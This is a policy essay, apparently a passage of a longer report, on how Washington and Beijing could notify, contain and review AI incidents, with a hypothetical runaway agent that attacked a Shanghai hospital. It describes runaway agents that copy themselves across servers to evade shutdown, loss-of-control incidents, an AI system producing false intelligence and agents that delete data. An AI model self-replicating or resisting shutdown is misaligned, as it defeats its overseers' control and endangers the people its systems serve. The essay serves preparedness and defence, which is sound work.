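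### Whether receivers respond as expected

Experiments on costly signals have given mixed results. In three controlled experiments, Quek (2016), *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found that senders with a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to pay a cost to show it, as the theory predicts. But the receivers did not back down, although the senders expected them to.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, got a more encouraging result from a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs changed how the politicians, and the public, judged a leader's resolve. Politicians are better stand-ins for the people who would read a notification. However, both studies were about showing resolve, while a government reporting an accident wants to show that it meant no harm. Neither study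 gives any reason to think the real numbers would be as favourable as 80% and 10%.

An attempt at reassurance can backfire, as it did in a crisis simulation from the 2010s that one of its organisers describes in War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*. The American players moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to calm Beijing. The Chinese players became deeply alarmed because they thought the carrier was now better placed to launch an attack and harder to hit.

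Stopping an agent on schedule could have the same effect. Washington would mean to show that the intrusion was over, but Beijing might conclude that the Americans could switch off part of its power grid whenever they liked. The two governments could reduce this risk by discussing beforehand which kinds of proof each would find convincing. They could also practise this in drills, where one side invents an accident and the other says what proof would have changed its mind.

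### Minutes, days and forged messages

How much time a state has to notify another depends on which system the agent has entered. According to The Straits Times, the American and Chinese experts who proposed limits on AI in cyberattacks warn that interference with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. No company could search its logs that fast, so the notifying state could do little more than ask the other side to wait.

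Leaders would often have time to use even a slow warning. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran, players did not learn until about a week into the story that runaway agents were to blame, so a message that took two days could have helped them. Shamir and colleagues found that without agreed thresholds, the European players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. International negotiations were also too slow to help during the crisis. These delays are a good reason to decide the format of a warning in advance, though the European scenario involved criminals misusing a model, not an accident between rivals.

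The receiver also has to check that the message is real. AI can now imitate an official's voice or writing, so Kahl proposes that the two governments promise not to fake each other's communications and agree on ways to verify text and speech. The War on the Rocks assessment of the new channel describes how Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because an AI system had produced false intelligence. Participants in the workshop that Shoker and colleagues reported on also thought that, with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two. A third country could forge a denial to protect its own attack, or forge a threat to provoke a fight, though codes agreed in advance would make forgery harder.

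An attacker could also use the channel to stall, sending reassuring updates while its agent kept working. The victim loses little if it keeps defending itself, since it can disconnect machines, change passwords and block the agent without waiting for an answer. Only retaliation has to wait, and the victim can limit how long. It also helps if the attacker announces when the agent will stop, because the victim can check whether it does.

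### Would a channel make accidents more common?

Freeman and McFarland's "seatbelts for speeders" argument implies that a government with an easy way to explain accidents may take more risks. How much this matters depends on how much more risk it takes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents cause 40 serious accidents a year and 5% of them lead to a dangerous crisis, or two crises a year. If warnings cut that share to 2%, accidents would have to rise above 100 a year before the channel caused more crises than it prevented.

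A rise that large seems unlikely among AI companies. A notification wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits, fines or angry customers, and it would reveal the accident to the developer's own government. Armed forces are a greater worry, because a commander who knew that Washington could blame a malfunction might send a hacking agent closer to a Chinese military network. Each such incident would make the next denial harder to believe, but the commander might not be the one who had to issue it.

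The nuclear simulation offers some evidence that reassurance can encourage the other side to escalate. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably signalled restraint and showed it, and its opponents escalated because they expected that restraint. It won none of those games against the other models. But credibility didn't always lead to aggression. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other credible and played for 40 turns, while two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible and reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. The players were AI models given only the scenario, and human leaders have more to lose, so the result is more a reason to watch for this problem than a forecast.

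### The record of confidence-building measures

Older confidence-building measures have worked best in ordinary encounters. South China Morning Post's *US and China can show world leadership by safeguarding military AI* calls the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement highly successful at reducing collisions and near collisions between American and Soviet ships and aircraft. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) says such measures rarely succeed and reports that scenario exercises suggest they may not work in a full-blown crisis. Both judgements can be right, because a rule about who gives way helps captains who want to avoid a collision but does little once their governments have decided to fight.

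New technology can also fall outside old rules. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel, flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea and then hit it. *Uncrewed but Confident* explains that this conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. One of its proposals is a way for an uncrewed aircraft or ship to signal that its operators have lost control. An AI agent under test could similarly leave its developer's contact details in any system it entered. An attacker could copy those details, so they would prove little about the agent's origin, but the victim would know whom to ask.

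The War on the Rocks assessment applies this history to the channel agreed in September 2026. It finds that the channel has no means of verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of power in AI. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia said it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. The assessment nevertheless concludes that well-defined efforts to help rivals communicate are often better than nothing, though unlikely to deter aggression. The evidence supports this modest claim, and a channel can still help two governments that both want to avoid a war.

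Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could easily set up a notification mechanism, but that it was unclear whether they would use it effectively. He also noted that the mechanism did not include private companies. This could be a serious weakness, because companies hold most of the proof. Only the developer can search the agent's logs, stop it at an announced time and explain how it got in. If the developer refused, or its lawyers needed a few days, Washington could send only the denial.

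## After the alert: containment, other states and review

After a warning, somebody has to stop the agent or limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. The developer can shut down its own copy of the model. But an agent that has been loose for some hours may be using accounts and computers in several countries, and the developer controls few of them.

### Stopping a runaway agent

Suppose the agent that disabled the Shanghai hospital's records had also used a stolen credit card to rent a server in Singapore, where it left a program that kept attacking other hospitals. Containing it would take at least five steps:

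- The company shuts down the agent, which does not stop the program in Singapore.
- Banks and internet companies cancel the cards, passwords and access keys the agent was using.
- The cloud company in Singapore copies the server's disk and then disconnects the server. If it wiped the disk first, it would destroy some of the best evidence of what the agent did.
- Washington and Beijing exchange signs of intrusion, such as file names and network addresses, so that each can search for the agent elsewhere.
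- Chinese officials warn other Chinese hospitals, which Washington has no practical way of reaching.

Timing matters most if the agent can replace the servers it loses. Suppose copies of it are running on three servers, each in a different country, and together they can set up one new server an hour. If the three governments shut down one server an hour between them, about three will always be left. If they shut down all three at the same moment, none will be left to set up another. In this case the governments would have to agree on a time and act together, not just exchange messages.

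Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud companies watch their data centres for signs that an AI system is copying itself, and cut off the hardware it needs to spread. Both measures draw on *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). A developer in trouble could also call on outside experts it had vetted beforehand.

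Containment may not always work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases where it would be impossible. Disconnecting a whole data centre to stop one agent would fall into the first category, because every other customer would lose service too. If nobody can regain control, the remaining option is resilience, which means leaving the AI system as little as possible to attack. Governments would have to pay for most of that work before an incident, because rebuilding a country's hospital networks, for example, would take too long once one had begun.

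### Limiting the damage from a leaked model

Containing a stolen model takes longer. Hosting sites can remove copies of the files, and the developer can usually ask them to do so under copyright law. Removal makes the model harder to find but does not delete copies on private computers or file-sharing networks. It is still worth doing in the first hours, when few people have downloaded the files.

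Cloud companies can also look for customers who are running the model on a large scale. A new customer who rents hundreds of advanced chips is easy to notice, but the company usually can't tell which model the chips are running without inspecting the customer's files. This check would miss a gang that uses its own hardware, so it is more likely to catch careless thieves than careful ones.

Repairing the software flaws that the model could exploit helps wherever the copies are. Countries need to cooperate on these repairs because software made in one country may run in another. Chinese rules in force since 2021 complicate this cooperation by requiring makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. An American developer that told a Chinese software maker about a flaw would have to assume that the Chinese government would learn of it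 before most users had installed a repair. The US government might therefore hesitate to share flaws that Chinese intelligence could use.

China has shown some interest in common rules for reporting software flaws. During UN talks on cyber security, it was among the states that supported making responsible reporting of these flaws a global confidence-building measure, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026). The proposal did not make the final list.

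### Who has the power to act

A government can't normally disconnect or search a computer in another country, just as it can't normally send its police there. The table shows who could take each step and when another government would have to help.

| Step | Who can take it | When a foreign government's help is needed | Likely authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and cancel its accounts | The developer, banks and internet companies | If a company abroad refuses | The companies' contracts with their users |
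| Disconnect a rented server | The cloud company | If the company is abroad and refuses | Its contract with the customer, or else a local court order or emergency power |
| Remove programs the agent left behind | The owners of the infected machines | If the owners are abroad and can't be reached | The owner's consent or a local warrant |
| Warn hospitals and power companies | The government of the country they are in | Always, if they are abroad | Its ordinary dealings with those organisations |
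| Take down copies of a stolen model | Hosting sites | If a site abroad ignores the developer | Copyright or trade secret law |
| Look for large-scale use of a stolen model | Cloud companies | If the companies are abroad | Their contracts, within local privacy law |
| Repair flaws | Software makers | If a maker abroad does not respond | None needed |

The fastest way to get the server disconnected is through the cloud company's contract with its customer. These contracts generally forbid using servers for attacks, so the company in Singapore could disconnect the server as soon as it believed the report. It would believe a message from the Singaporean government much more readily than an email from a stranger.

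A clean-up of the malicious program PlugX shows how governments can divide the work by using a shared tool, each on its own territory. French police and the security company Sekoia found a way to make the program delete itself. The FBI then obtained warrants and used the method on about 4,200 computers in the United States, the Justice Department announced in January 2025. But France and the United States are allies, and American prosecutors said the Chinese government had paid the hackers who developed that version of the program.

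Formal legal requests would be too slow for the first day. The United States and China have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2000, but it covers criminal matters, and an accident may not involve a crime. The UN's Hanoi Convention on cybercrime also relies on legal assistance and voluntary cooperation, so it is of little use if a state refuses to help, as CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* points out. The article cites the online fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020 although their locations are known. It calls for the UN to spell out what a state must do once it knows that criminals are using computers on its territory. Such guidance could also cover runaway agents.

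### China's emergency system

China already has a general system for emergencies into which AI incidents could fit. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and the national standards committee TC260 has adopted them for generative AI. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan named AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring. Zhang and colleagues propose measures for each phase:

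1. In prevention and preparedness, developers would decide in advance which dangerous abilities would oblige them to add safeguards. They would also set up channels to the authorities for disclosing incidents.
2. In monitoring and early warning, developers would test their models regularly and watch for suspicious requests from users.
3. In response and rescue, developers would suspend or restrict access to a dangerous model, both for the public and for their own staff, while cloud companies cut off its hardware.
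4. In recovery and reconstruction, the companies would investigate what went wrong, update their safeguards and rehearse similar incidents.

Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes, rather than the third, which they compare to "fire escapes" that limit losses once a fire has started. Their main proposal, that developers publish safety policies and follow them, would do little for the Shanghai hospital after an American agent had got in. The hospital would then need the third phase most, and their measures for it are brief and mostly for companies.

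A case from early 2026 better shows how quickly Chinese authorities can warn people. OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor such agents and shut down abnormal behaviour at once.

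China has a technical team that can warn operators across the country. But the OpenClaw warnings were about a general risk, and officials had days or weeks to write them. Passing on an American notification at 3 a.m. on a Saturday would be much harder.

Democracies would have to create some of these powers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, proposes that governments prepare emergency powers that take effect when an agreed trigger is met. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system for a limited time and activate international channels, subject to court review. These powers would also help a foreign government that sent a warning, because the official who received it could order a reluctant cloud company to act.

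### Two parties or many

In the Shanghai case, Washington can't leave Singapore out, because the server is there. But it could tell Singapore only about the server and keep everything else between itself and Beijing.

Two governments can agree on a format and a drill for a warning channel much sooner than twenty can, and neither has to wait for other governments to approve a message. A two-party channel is also easier to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each government that receives a sensitive message has a 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is then 2% with one recipient, about 10% with five and about 91% with 120. Because the risk grows with the number of recipients, a government would not describe an unrepaired flaw to the whole world.

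The argument for including more states is that the victims may be outside the two countries that share a line. A line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia when an American agent got into its health portal. Experts at the meeting reported on by The Future Society noted that an incident in one country can come from a model developed in a second and running on computers in a third. Separate channels for every pair of countries would be impractical, since twenty countries would need 190 channels, while a shared directory would need only twenty entries.

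A message can meet both concerns if it separates advice on protection from technical details. Washington could send the full message to Beijing and Singapore, and only the advice to every other country where the agent may have gone.

Beijing might object even to sharing protective advice, since it could show other countries where Chinese hospitals were weak. An early proposal for the UN's directory of contacts would have required the contacts involved to consent before anyone shared information with third parties, according to Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals*. That rule makes sense for information about victims, but it would be a mistake to apply it to protective advice, because one embarrassed government could stop others from hearing about a danger to their own hospitals.

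### What already exists

Four wider schemes could carry or support such warnings. Only two of them, the UN directory and the network of government AI institutes, are operating, and neither was set up to handle AI emergencies.

| Scheme | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| UN directory of cyber contacts | Named contacts in more than 120 countries, email tests and a simulation | A standard message format; real-time sharing of information |
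| Network of government AI institutes | Joint research and testing; contacts with developers | Emergency duties and rapid-response teams |
| Wilkinson and colleagues' ready-made agreements | Examples from other fields | Any such agreement for AI |
| The Future Society's preparedness work | Expert meetings and recommendations | Compulsory drills and secure channels across borders |

#### The UN directory

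UN members agreed in 2022 to set up a directory of officials whom other governments could contact about cyber incidents. It opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, and by October 2025 more than 120 had joined, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). An agent's break-in at a foreign hospital is a cyber incident whatever caused it, so governments could use the directory today for a case like the Shanghai one. A stolen model that nobody has used yet is less clearly a cyber incident.

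The UN's disarmament office tests the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. This helps find dead addresses, but a contact could pass the test and still be far too slow to respond to an AI agent. The Shanghai hospital, for example, had its records back after nine hours. The contacts also took part in a first simulation exercise in March 2025. Dominioni reports that states have made such tests a regular duty but have yet to agree on a standard message format, which would be voluntary.

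Governments deliberately limited the directory. Some objected to adding a platform for sharing information in real time, or to letting anyone use the directory to pass political judgement on another state's actions. Governments including China and the United States were also cautious about proposals for dedicated contacts in private companies. Without these contacts, AI incidents would be harder to handle, because an official in the directory would have to find the right company before answering a question about its agent.

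The UN has since created a permanent body for cyber talks, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegates described AI as a way for attackers to find flaws and work faster, but there were also calls not to duplicate the UN's other talks on AI. Both sets of talks could easily fail to cover an AI agent that breaks into a network by accident. One link between them is the Global Mechanism's chair, who also helps to lead the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

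Many of the people who handle break-ins were missing from that session. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, including security companies, and that Russia alone objected to 43. One government's objection is enough to block an applicant. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow says it objected because some of the groups had made politicised judgements. Kommersant adds that European states rejected some Russian applicants too. The dispute makes technical experts less likely to help improve the directory, though it doesn't affect the directory directly.

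#### The network of AI institutes

The government institutes that test AI models have expertise that many of the directory's contacts may lack. They already do research together, and their agreements with developers give them access that few other public bodies have. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest giving the institutes formal duties in a crisis. They also suggest using the institutes' network as the base for teams of experts who could help any member diagnose an incident, much as WHO sends doctors to outbreaks.

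The institutes can't order a company to do anything, so another body would have to order a server shut down. The Future Society explains that governments designed the institutes to give technical support, and that developers might cooperate less freely if the institutes could also punish them. Their lack of enforcement power may help in the first hours of an incident, since a company's engineers will probably talk more openly to testers than to a regulator.

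The network would also be of little use between Washington and Beijing, because China was not among its founding members in 2024. Wilkinson and colleagues think that response teams are most feasible between allies, who already trust each other with intelligence. But if the American institute, CAISI, also staffed the American end of a channel to Beijing, as Karson and Koh propose, its engineers could warn China and the allies at the same time.

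#### Agreements drafted in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on much before a serious AI crisis, so they want diplomats to draft agreements now and have them ready when leaders are frightened enough to sign. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, which drew on a text that had been ready for years. Each draft would fix its main obligations in advance but be divided into separate parts, so governments could choose the ones that suited the crisis.

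The two governments could also agree on how to contain an incident. For example, each might promise that if the other reported a runaway agent on a server, it would ask the cloud company to disconnect the server within an hour and save a copy of the disk. Officials could test the wording in drills without either president having to sign anything.

The paper's cases suggest that cooperation after an AI incident could depend on how soon governments agree about the cause. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, experts in companies and governments exchanged information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread the same evening by registering an internet address. During COVID-19, arguments over where the virus came from made cooperation harder.

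Whether governments use a draft also depends on political will at the time, as Wilkinson and colleagues partly concede. An agreement that leaders sign in the second week of a crisis comes too late to help on the first night. The containment promise would be more useful if the two governments adopted it before an incident.

#### Preparedness at home

Experts at The Future Society's meeting worried about whether organisations could carry out their plans for AI incidents. Many have never tried their plan. Staff may have trained so long ago that they have forgotten it, or the models may have changed so much that it no longer works. The Future Society recommends regular exercises, which aviation and nuclear power already require, and secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. It would also let national systems differ as long as they can exchange information, which would suit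 the United States and China better than a common set of rules. These ideas gained support at the meeting but were not a consensus of the experts.

### Reviewing the incident without blame

Once the hospital is running again, both governments will want to know how the agent escaped and whether it could happen again. Godek and Elmgren would have a standing US-China body investigate. The review could turn into an argument about compensation.

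Aviation has a rule to prevent this. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the crash happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. Investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. Courts can still punish people, but in separate proceedings.

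Software companies have a similar practice, the "blameless postmortem", which Zhang and colleagues recommend for AI developers in China. The people closest to a failure know most about it, and they are more likely to describe their mistakes if they don't expect punishment. The Future Society wants companies to go further and report each incident, its root cause and what they have changed.

In the Shanghai case, the aviation rule would put China in charge, with an American representative and the company's engineers taking part. The two governments worked together in this way during a bad period in their relations, after a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people. American investigators took part because the aircraft was American-made, and their laboratory in Washington helped recover the data from its flight recorders.

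The investigation was not open, however. China's regulator finished a preliminary report on time but missed the one-year target for a final report. Meanwhile, the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had crashed the aircraft deliberately. A Chinese official could conclude that sharing data with Americans leads to embarrassing leaks, and an American official could conclude that China withholds findings it doesn't like.

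The rule is weaker still when a state is responsible. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Soviet searchers found the flight recorders within weeks, but Moscow hid them until 1992. If an AI agent escaped from a military unit, the state responsible would probably hide evidence from a review too.

AI also lacks some of the conditions that make the aviation rule work. An investigator can examine a wrecked engine without learning how to build a better one, but a model's weights and test records are among its developer's most valuable secrets. Wilkinson and colleagues say China can't accept outside access to confidential weights, and an American company would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials such access. China would also be reluctant to let Americans examine a hospital's network. And if most of the known accidents involve American agents,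 Washington may feel that it is always the one admitting to them.

Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend joint attribution, in which several governments investigate together and publicly name whoever caused a crisis. Allies have used it against Russia. Between Washington and Beijing, it would hinder a no-blame review, because neither side would supply evidence for a public accusation against itself. The two could reserve the review for incidents that both accepted were accidents, and argue about the others in separate talks.

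Even then, a joint investigation like those used in aviation is probably too much to ask at first, and a written exchange would be easier. Each side would investigate on its own territory and answer the same few questions within 30 days: when the agent got in, why nobody stopped it sooner, which warnings arrived late and what has changed since. This would not require Washington to hand over the model or Beijing to open the hospital's network. If the two timelines differed, engineers could compare the relevant logs, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did.

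The governments would also have to promise not to use each other's answers as evidence in court or in a trade dispute, though American and Chinese prosecutors could still bring cases using evidence they gathered themselves. The promise would be hard to keep after serious damage, so the first reviews should probably cover near misses, where there is little to sue over and the company may still have complete records.
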